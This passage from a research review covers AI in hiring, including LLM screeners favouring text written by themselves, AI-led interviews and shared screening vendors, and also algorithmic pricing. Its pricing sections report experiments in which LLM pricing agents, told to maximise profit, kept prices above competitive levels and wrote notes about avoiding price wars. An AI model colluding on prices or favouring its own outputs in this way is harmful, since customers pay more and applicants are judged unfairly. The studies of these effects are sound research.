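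The vote reduced the bias by at least 60% for all three, but random votes from the two small LLMs would have achieved much of that. If each flipped a coin, they would disagree half the time, leaving the decision to the main evaluator, and agree the other half, settling it at random. This would halve the bias, but it would also make the screening worse at recognising good applicants. Xu and colleagues measured the effect on bias but not on accuracy, so an employer would need to check that the panel still picks the better résumés before relying on it.

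### When every applicant uses AI

Pagan and colleagues asked whether it matters which LLM an applicant uses, comparing only LLM-written letters. For each of ten job descriptions, they selected 50 real CVs, 25 a strong fit and 25 a moderate one. Eleven LLMs each wrote a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of the LLMs then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone and both together. Each evaluator scored everything four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

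When the evaluators saw only the letter, they clearly preferred those written by some models. They scored letters by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash an average of 0.45 points above the mean for the same candidate, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, 0.53 points below it. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the most favoured model's lead fell to 0.12 points. Some evaluators still favoured their own letters by more than that. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no self-preference.

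Small differences in score can still change who makes a shortlist. In the worst pairing, all the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and all the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. This mismatch pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half, in addition to the roughly two who dropped out even when everyone used the same writing model. The 1.8 is an average over nine evaluators, and individual evaluators displaced up to 3.2 candidates in certain pairings.

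Among real applicants, the strong candidates would rarely all use the least favoured model. Pagan and colleagues chose the two laptop models to represent people who can't pay for AI, but many of those people would probably use a free online chatbot instead. Both laptop models are also small, so the experiment can't show whether their letters scored badly because of size or some other difference.

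### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' figures are on different scales. Xu and colleagues measured how often an LLM picked one text over another, and a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large bias. An evaluator that always rated its own summary 0.1 points higher would pick it every time, a bias of 100%. On Pagan and colleagues' scale, the same preference would be a gap of 0.1.

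The evaluators also had different amounts of information. In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, they saw two short paragraphs about the same person, so they had little to judge except the writing. Pagan and colleagues' evaluators could compare different candidates' qualifications, and who wrote the letter mattered less when they saw the CV. The effect is therefore probably smaller than the 67–82% suggests when an employer gives its software the whole application.

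Finally, the studies compare different groups of applicants. Xu and colleagues found the largest effects when people who write for themselves compete with people who use an LLM. Pagan and colleagues studied competition between LLM users, where Xu and colleagues also found smaller and less consistent biases. Pagan and colleagues argue that their displacement figures are probably a lower bound, because people who avoid AI would face a larger gap. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

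### AI-led interviews

Employers can also use AI to collect new information about applicants. The strongest evidence in favour of this comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a field experiment at the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. The firm was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications in the first two groups.

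Human recruiters made the hiring decision in every group, based on a standardised test and the interview, even when the AI conducted it. Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days, according to the study's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

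The retention figure counts all applicants, including those who never got an offer. Since job starts rose by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%, people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay 30 days as those who started after a human one. The firm still benefited, because it filled more jobs without losing new employees faster. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

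The transcripts suggest why the AI did well. It interviewed applicants more consistently than human interviewers did, while still responding to what each person said, and it collected more information relevant to hiring. Variation among human interviews makes candidates harder to compare.

The AI interviews had some drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of them and that applicants found the AI much less natural. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, which could be a serious problem for an employer that already has too many applications. The results come from one firm testing its own software on one kind of job, so they may not apply to specialist or senior positions.

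This experiment doesn't address self-preference, because people judged the interviews. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) extends live testing to AI that evaluates applicants, with a field experiment on recorded interviews and AI assessment of the answers.

### What researchers have not yet observed

None of the studies reported here measured self-preference in an employer's live screening, so they don't show how many real applicants have lost an interview because of it. Nor did any study follow applicants over several rounds to see whether they changed their writing in response to a screener. Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated hiring could lead to "lock-in", with the dominant LLM's style becoming standard among applicants, but their simulation covers only one round of shortlisting.

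Pagan and colleagues' results suggest how applicants might adapt. When the evaluators saw only the letter, they rewarded similarity to the job advertisement more than any other feature. Applicants who discovered this could ask their LLMs to echo the advertisement more closely. If everyone did so, the advantage would disappear, and the loop would settle with all the letters looking alike and employers learning little from any of them. The loop could also continue if employers changed their screeners in response and applicants adapted again. Finding out which happens would require records from the same employers and applicants over several rounds of hiring, including which LLMs each side used.

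## Does shared screening software reject the same people everywhere?

Many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, as of May 2023. Under such an algorithmic monoculture, employers might hire weaker people overall, and some applicants might be rejected by every employer.

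### How more accurate software can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can be a mistake for every employer to use the same screening software, even if the software judges applicants better than recruiters do and there are only two employers. In their model, each employer fills one job from the same pool of candidates, ranking them with either its own recruiter or software available to both employers. The software is more accurate, but it gives both employers the same ranking, whereas two recruiters make independent mistakes. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

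A small example shows the problem. Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. Each recruiter has a 50% chance of ranking her first, and the software has a 70% chance. A ranking that misses her puts her too low for an employer to reach. Each employer's chance of hiring her then depends on what both employers use:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the software |
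|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Employer uses the software | 52.5% | 35% |

Each employer does better with the software whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. One of them then hires her 70% of the time, because both miss her whenever the shared software does. With two recruiters it would have been 75%, because the second might spot her when the first does not.

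Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. They prove that for any level of recruiter accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will produce the same result under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the employer that hires last must do better when the other used a less accurate ranking. In the example, the paradox appears only if the software's chance of spotting the best candidate is between about 67% and 75%. Below that range, the employers wouldn't both choose the software, and above it, the shared software beats two recruiters.

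The loss also has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the model to any number of employers and sources of advice. They proved that when each employer chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. In the example, the employers do best when one uses the software and the other uses its recruiter, which gives them an 85% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate. The proof assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, and the guarantee weakens if the rankings are systematically biased. The guarantee also covers only the quality of the people hired, so it doesn't protect an applicant whom every employer rejects.

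### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues studied what happens to applicants, with data from pymetrics, a vendor that screens people by how they play online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics provided the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

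Applicants played 12 or 16 games intended to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58.2% of applications. If someone applied to another pymetrics-screened position within 330 days, the company reused their gameplay.

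The data include 555 models, although HR Dive, a trade publication, says that the researchers used one algorithm for all the positions. Only 42 of the models served more than one company. If the same model assessed someone for two employers, that person would get the same score both times, but this rarely happened. More often, different models assessed the same gameplay.

### The four-fifths rule

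American regulators use the four-fifths rule to look for possible discrimination in hiring. They divide a group's pass rate at a selection step by the pass rate of the group with the highest one. If the result is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, the step has an adverse impact on that first group. This can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove the employer broke the law.

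When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, pymetrics passed. It recommended 52.5% of Black, 53.3% of Asian, 56.8% of Hispanic and 58.3% of White applicants, so the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate was about 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had also pooled its data and found no differences large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

But regulators apply the rule to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) had an adverse impact on them. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions did (5.3%). Only six positions had an adverse impact on Hispanic applicants and four on White applicants. These figures include a statistical correction, because testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance. Without the correction, the count for Black applicants would be 136.

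The affected positions received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. The share of applicants who applied to at least one affected position was higher, at 30.7% for Black applicants and 18.5% for Asian applicants. Two university summaries, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), mistakenly describe the 25.9% and 14.7% figures as shares of applicants.

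Pooling results across positions can hide such disparities. Stanford HAI gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. A large gap in a few positions can also shrink when averaged with many others. If the software had recommended Black applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. That is about 29% of their applications to those positions, but only about 7% of all their applications.

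Nobody yet knows what causes the disparities. The games don't ask about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guesses that gameplay acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and attitudes to risk may depend on whether a person has ever been poor. She adds that the models learn from each firm's current employees, who may not be very diverse, but says the study has no causal evidence. The study also didn't compare the software with recruiters filling the same jobs, so Stanford HAI goes too far in saying that these tools "increase racial bias".

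Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). It had earlier stated in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* that applicants of different races have "nearly equal chances of advancing". That summary describes an outside audit carried out for a New York City law. Bommasani and colleagues say that the official guidance for this law appears to have auditors combine data from different positions and employers. If the auditor did so, its result and the researchers' could both be correct.

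### Systemic rejection

A person is systemically rejected when every decision-maker they applied to rejects them. Bommasani and colleagues counted a "not recommended" rating from the software as a rejection, because the average position received 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone with that rating.

If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the chance of failing at all of them would fall quickly:

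four positions: 0.418⁴ ≈ 3%

ten positions: 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%

In the data, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, and neither did 4% of those who applied to ten.

This calculation is a simplification, because some positions are harder to get than others. Suppose half of the applicants each choose four positions with rejection rates of 20%, and the other half choose four with rejection rates of 63.6%. The average rejection rate is still 41.8%, but independent decisions would now reject about 8% of applicants from all four. The study's baseline accounts for such differences by multiplying the actual rejection rates of the positions each person chose, then averaging the results over everyone who sent the same number of applications. The observed rate of systemic rejection was significantly above this baseline for every number of applications.

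Shared software may not explain all of the excess. The baseline treats each decision as if it concerned a different, randomly chosen applicant. But some people are a poor match for most of the jobs they want, and even recruiters working separately would tend to reject them. The study had no independent measure of ability, so it can't show how much of the agreement between models was justified.

Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment to test whether systemic rejection also exceeds the baseline when companies don't share a vendor. In that experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications with invented résumés to 108 large American companies, mostly in the Fortune 500. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name and other key characteristics as one applicant, and counted an application as rejected if the company didn't call back.

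| Positions applied to | Rejected by all, pymetrics | Rejected by all, Fortune 500 | Baseline, Fortune 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

Systemic rejection after four applications was much more common in the Fortune 500 data, because those companies called back only about a quarter of applicants. But across all numbers of applications, the Fortune 500 rates were statistically consistent with independent decisions, unlike the pymetrics rates.

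The comparison is less conclusive than it looks because the résumés were designed to be equally appealing, which left the companies little difference in quality to agree about. Real applicants vary much more, so their results could exceed the baseline even if no two employers shared a vendor. A better test would follow real applicants to employers with unrelated screening systems.

The 4% figure for ten positions also represents only about 21 people, because 522 people applied to exactly ten. About 84% of applicants applied to a single pymetrics position. The figure for four positions is much more reliable, since 35,712 people applied to that many and roughly 3,600 of them got no recommendation. Those who got no recommendation may still have found work through employers that didn't use pymetrics.

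The study also doesn't show whom the employers hired. Some clients divided the scores into finer categories, and recruiters may have considered some people the software did not recommend. Earlier research on smaller pools of applicants found that people in the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time.

Finally, the data predate the rapid spread of AI that followed ChatGPT's release, as eWeek's *Stanford Study* notes. LLMs that read CVs may behave differently from game-based models and can have other biases, such as self-preference.

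### Would applying more widely help?

A person normally gets an answer only from the employers they apply to. But a pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same gameplay, so Bommasani and colleagues could find out what would have happened if people had applied everywhere. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 models and got results for 939 applicants. Even the least successful of these got recommendations from 52 models, or about 11%.

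Nobody applies to every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they identified models that shared at least one applicant with the models that had actually screened that person. They then drew random sets of different sizes from these models, which averaged 145 per person. People needed 25 applications for the average rate of systemic rejection to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the independent baseline. The simple calculation, which applies a 41.8% rejection rate to every application, gives eight.

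People's results vary widely around the average. If the least successful applicant chose models at random, ten applications would all fail about a third of the time, and 25 would all fail about 6% of the time. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would take more attempts.

In Smith, Bana advises job seekers to apply widely, because extra applications through the same screening process don't lead to new evaluations. This advice may be hard to follow, since applicants often can't tell which vendor an employer uses until they reach the test.

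### Is shared screening a loop?

Shared screening isn't a closed loop in itself, because a rejection by one employer doesn't change an applicant's score at another. Reusing the gameplay for 330 days repeats the same input without feeding any output back in.

A retraining loop could form through hiring. pymetrics trains its models on current employees, some of whom may have been hired after pymetrics recommended them. Suppose a fifth of the staff in a role leave each year, regardless of how they were hired, and all their replacements have passed the software's screening. After three years, about 49% of the staff would be people the software had recommended. If the employer used them as examples for a new model, that model would partly learn from the old one's choices. Selective labels would make a mistake hard to notice, because the employer wouldn't see how rejected applicants would have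 done the job.

The loop might still be weak, because the employer chooses which employees to use as examples and could pick those who perform best or who joined by another route. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether new hires became training examples or whether disparities grew from one model version to the next.

Another loop could run through an applicant's work history. Repeated rejection can prolong unemployment, and research cited in the study suggests that long unemployment reduces the chances of later interviews. The pymetrics models didn't use work history, so this loop would have to involve another stage of hiring, such as a recruiter's review of the CV. The study did not measure this loop either.

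Employers could begin to test for a retraining loop by letting a random group of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores, as Bana advises in Smith. As in the lending experiments, this would provide outcome data on people the software would normally reject. An employer that repeated the test after each retraining could see whether the model was getting better or worse at choosing people who could do the job.

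## Can pricing algorithms keep prices high without an agreement?

Prices in the interaction loop between the two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs kept rising because each program's rule only multiplied the other's price. A loop in which prices stabilize is harder to notice, and the stable price can be supracompetitive, meaning higher than competition between independent sellers would produce.

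Sellers who agree to keep prices high break competition law. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high by responding to each other, without communication or agreement. For example, if one of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road cuts its price and the other matches it within the hour, the cut brings in few new customers and both stations earn less on every litre. After this has happened a few times, neither owner sees any point in cutting, although the two have never spoken. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether software can end up doing the same.

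### The standard laboratory market

Many of these experiments use a simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). A few sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Each customer picks one product or buys nothing. The market has logit demand, in which a lower price attracts more customers but never all of them:

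share of customers = e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) ÷ (1 + the sum of e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) over all sellers)

Here *p* is a seller's price and 2 is the quality of the product. The 0.25 reflects how different the products are. If it were smaller, customers would switch more readily to save money. The 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1, so a seller's profit per round is its share of customers times (*p* − 1).

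*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version with four sellers. If all four charge the competitive price of 1.33, each serves about 25% of customers and earns 0.08, and no seller can earn more in that round by changing its own price. The monopoly price, which a single owner of all four products would choose, is 2.05. At that price, each seller serves only 19% of customers but earns 0.20, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 2% to 24%.

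The collusion index shows where a market lies between these two benchmarks:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. Because it measures profit and not price, a low value doesn't always mean low prices. If all four sellers charged 3.00, for example, they would lose so many customers that each would earn only 0.03. The index would be about −0.4, although customers would pay far more than a monopolist would charge.

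### When does an undercut pay?

Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05 and one of them cuts its price to 1.50. Its share of customers rises from 19% to 68% and its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, while each rival's profit falls to 0.08. The cut would be profitable if there were only one round.

Now suppose the rivals respond by charging the competitive price forever, so that the seller earns 0.08 in every later round. Whether the cut still pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a seller values a profit of 1 in the next round compared with a profit of 1 now. The two choices are worth:

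keep the price at 2.05: 0.20 + 0.20δ + 0.20δ² + … = 0.20 ÷ (1 − δ)

undercut: 0.34 + 0.08δ + 0.08δ² + … = 0.34 + 0.08δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the price is at least as good if

0.20 ≥ 0.34(1 − δ) + 0.08δ

δ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54

The cut to 1.50 therefore doesn't pay if the seller values next round's profit at more than about 54% of this round's. A slightly smaller cut, to 1.60, gives the highest one-round profit, about 0.355 by the demand formula, and raises the threshold to about 56%. With only two sellers, the threshold is about 40%, according to Calvano and colleagues.

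Real sellers easily meet this condition if they change prices often. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a business that reprices daily has a δ of about 0.9999. The punishment can also be temporary. With a δ of 0.95, two rounds at the competitive price cost the seller more than it gained from the cut. Tacit collusion is difficult because the sellers have to settle on a high price without discussing it, and each has to expect the others to respond to a cut.

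### Q-learning

Calvano and colleagues gave the pricing decisions to Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each price it could charge. In the main experiment, two sellers choose among 15 prices, and the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. This makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

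new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × the best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest round gets. At first the program chooses prices at random, but over time it increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate. Nobody programs it with the concept of a competitor or the idea that high prices might be desirable.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and nearly all settled into stable behavior. Across 10,000 combinations, the average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90. Prices were usually somewhat below the monopoly level. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it by temporarily charging less too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion fell as the number of sellers rose, but it remained substantial with three or four.

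Two further tests suggest that punishment kept the prices high. In one, the researchers gave future profits much less weight, setting δ to 0.35, and the index fell to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of the remaining 0.16 could come from the limited choice of prices alone. In the other, they removed the programs' memory of past prices, so a seller couldn't react to a price cut, and the index was again low.

The programs learned very slowly, however. With settings in the middle of the range, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about 19 months at one price change a minute and more than 2,300 years at one a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few companies would let a program experiment with random prices for long.

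### LLMs as sellers

LLMs don't need this training, because they already have general knowledge about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote for itself in the previous round. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation, or saying that its rival was a computer program.

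The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One ended by repeating the importance of profit and stated that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit-focused one led to much higher prices and brought total profits close to the monopoly level. The extra information about lower prices doesn't explain the difference, since LLMs with the profit-focused instructions answered correctly when asked whether undercutting increases sales.

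*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and found a weaker effect. Average prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused instructions and 29% of runs with the other instructions. Only about 5% of the profit-focused runs exceeded the monopoly price. The wording of the instructions therefore affects prices for more than one LLM, but the original finding that both versions produce high prices was not replicated.

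Fish and colleagues also looked for the reasons in the LLMs' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from runs with the profit-focused instructions.

This is only a correlation, so the researchers changed the notes. They returned to an early round of each run, replaced one LLM's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let it set its price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices for two sellers. The effect was larger with the instructions that mentioned undercutting (0.058) than with the profit-focused ones (0.020). Erasing the old notes can't by itself explain the rise, because inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices.

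The trials show that what an LLM writes about price wars can affect its prices. But fewer than 0.3% of the original sentences mentioned a price war, so such notes may not account for most of the price difference between the two sets of instructions.

The prices also fit a pattern of reward and punishment. On average, an LLM followed its rival's price cuts and increases, and the response faded over several rounds. A seller that simply moved its price partway toward its rival's last price would produce the same pattern, although this kind of copying can also discourage price cuts, as it does at the two petrol stations.

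### Markets with different LLMs

Both sellers use the same software in these main experiments, but real competitors may buy from different suppliers. Lee tested this case with four LLMs from different companies. Each was its company's cheapest model, with reasoning off or set to the minimum, and all received the same instructions, adapted from the profit-focused version. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations of these models and measured the results over the last 50 rounds. A market counted as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those rounds.

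| LLMs used by the four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Markets that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
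| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The tendency to collude varied widely between LLMs. The GPT markets had the lowest collusion index but also the highest average price. In 14 of the 20 GPT markets, prices drifted to between about 2.8 and 3.2, which hurt both sellers and customers. In two others, prices fell below cost.

Using different LLMs did not reliably prevent high prices. The index averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which two sellers with different LLMs colluded about as much as two with the same LLM.

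The result depended more on which LLMs were in the market. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and they lowered their prices over about the first 30 rounds. After that, both mostly stopped reacting. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to stop at a higher price, even when the other two sellers used DeepSeek, which cut its prices readily. However, most of the differences between a mixture and its component LLMs are not statistically significant once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. The clearest difference is in the market with one seller of each LLM, where sellers colluded less than in the average single-LLM market.

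GPT sellers made markets much less stable. Only 11 of the 100 markets with at least one GPT seller settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. A GPT seller kept moving its price a little towards its rivals' prices, and the rivals responded, which led to further moves. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling, even alongside two Gemini sellers, whose own markets were among the most stable.

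### Why the seller that raises prices gains least

The Gemini sellers did most to raise prices, but they benefited less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers in their markets. In the markets shared with DeepSeek, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. At exactly those prices, each DeepSeek seller would attract 25% of customers and each Gemini seller 20%. The extra customers more than make up for DeepSeek's lower margin. Over the 20 markets, the profit index was 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers and 0.59 for the Gemini sellers.

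Economists have long described the same pattern among human sellers as price leadership. The leader keeps its price high, and followers charge slightly less and take some of its customers. The leader could discourage them by lowering its own price, but after round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered theirs in the next round only 22% of the time. GPT sellers earned even less than Gemini sellers because their prices kept drifting and tended to be too high just after a rival's cut and too low just after a rival's increase.

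This makes punishment a doubtful explanation for the high prices in Lee's markets. A Claude seller responded to an undercut 18% of the time, even less often than a Gemini seller. The LLMs' notes often mentioned stability and cooperation, so the LLMs may have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war that probably wouldn't have happened. Or they may simply have stopped changing their prices once the market was calm. Lee warns against treating the notes as evidence of what caused the high prices.

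### The dispute over mechanism

High prices alone don't prove collusion as economists usually define it. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives sellers a reason to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions, but also about how the programs arrive at high prices and whether those prices would last.

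Prices may also stay high because the programs explore too little, rather than because they punish undercutting. A Q-learning program updates its estimate for a price only when it charges that price. Suppose it tried a low price and earned little because its rival's price was also low. If it rarely tries the low price again, it may never discover that undercutting would now be profitable. A lender has a similar problem when it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that insufficient exploration can produce results that look like collusion. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend heavily on whether the program also learns from what other prices would have earned.

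An earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak supports this doubt. According to Calvano and colleagues, it produced high prices even among Q-learning programs that had no memory and were set to maximize only immediate profit, so they could not punish each other. The doubt applies less to Calvano and colleagues' own programs. At the settings the researchers examined most closely, both programs were making the best possible response to each other in about half the sessions. On average, a program earned only 0.2% less than it would have with a perfect response.

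*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a different standard for judging a learning program, based on regret. Regret is the difference between what the program earned and what it would have earned by sticking with the best single option through the same events. A good program's regret per round shrinks towards zero. Hartline notes that a simple rule related to memoryless Q-learning, which always picks the option with the best record so far, can fail this test completely. With two options, if the reward always goes to the one the rule didn't pick, the rule earns nothing, while sticking with either option would have earned the reward about half the time.

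A seller that keeps its price at 2.05 while its rivals do the same also has high regret, because it could have earned about 0.15 more per round by charging 1.60. This calculation assumes the rivals would not have changed their prices in response. High regret can therefore show that sellers aren't competing, but not whether they are avoiding punishment or have learned poorly.

### When sellers ignore their rivals

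Prices can also rise because sellers misjudge their customers. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study software that is simpler than Q-learning and, they believe, more common. Each seller estimates how its sales depend on its own price, without accounting for its rivals' prices, then picks the price that should earn the most.

For example, suppose two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are 10 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. The competitive price is 3.33. If the two prices have always moved together, a seller that raises its price by 1 sees its sales fall by only 1, because its rival's price also rises by 1 and offsets half of the loss. The seller concludes that its sales are 10 − its own price and charges 5, which is the monopoly price. Both sellers reach this price without punishing each other or looking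 at each other's prices.

Baek and colleagues show that prices can move together even if both sellers start with independent random prices. For instance, if those prices are similar on average and both too low, both sellers will raise them as they learn, and this shared trend makes the prices correlated. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages lead to prices above the competitive level. They also found the effect in simulations based on the Boston rental market. These simulations treated the observed rents as the competitive level, so they show what such software could do, not whether it has raised rents there.

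More reassuringly, Wu and Zeevi (2026) prove in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* that prices converge to the competitive level if the sellers keep making sufficiently large, independent random changes to their prices. Prices converge because these changes reveal how customers react to each seller's price separately. With too little experimentation, prices can end up near the competitive level, near the monopoly level or somewhere in between. The results are compatible with those of Baek and colleagues, because the sellers in that study stop experimenting after the initial phase.

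Wu and Zeevi also find that a seller who includes rivals' prices in its estimates earns more than one who ignores them, and that prices become competitive if all sellers do so. This suggests that high prices based on a mistake may not last once a seller has better software. High prices maintained by the threat of punishment would last longer, because even a well-informed rival would lose by undercutting.

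A company may not discover that its software is mistakenly keeping prices above the competitive level, though, because its profits will look good and its accounts won't show what a lower price would have earned. Customers pay the same high price whether the software is making this mistake or has learned to punish rivals' price cuts. To tell the two apart, an investigator could force one program to cut its price and watch the others. If they have learned to punish price cuts, they should lower their own prices for a while and then return to the earlier level. Programs that ignore rivals' prices would detect only a change in their own sales.

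### How realistic are these markets?

Automated pricing is common. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices in 2015. But firms rarely disclose what software they use, and Baek and colleagues doubt that much of it uses Q-learning, which is complex to set up and performs worse than simpler methods. LLMs don't need the long training that Q-learning does, and Fish and colleagues report that several large airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. In the experiments an LLM sets prices alone, but that may not be the case at these airlines.

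Some things are also easier for sellers in the laboratory market than in practice. Only two to four sellers compete, each with one product. They receive every rival's price after every round, and in the LLM experiments they are also given their exact costs. In the standard version, no new seller can enter, demand never changes, and no manager steps in when prices look strange. Fish and colleagues got similar results when they added random variation in demand, gave the sellers different products or software, and used a much newer model, GPT-5.2. Those checks make it less likely that the result depends on one detail of the setup, but they all keep the small, closed market.

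Lee's exact ranking of LLMs will probably become outdated quickly, since it covers only cheap models with little or no reasoning and one set of instructions. The large differences between models matter more when applying these results to a real market, because knowing that sellers use LLMs is not enough to predict their prices. Studies of fuel and rental prices avoid these artificial conditions, but researchers can't rerun a real market.

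## Have pricing algorithms raised prices in real markets?

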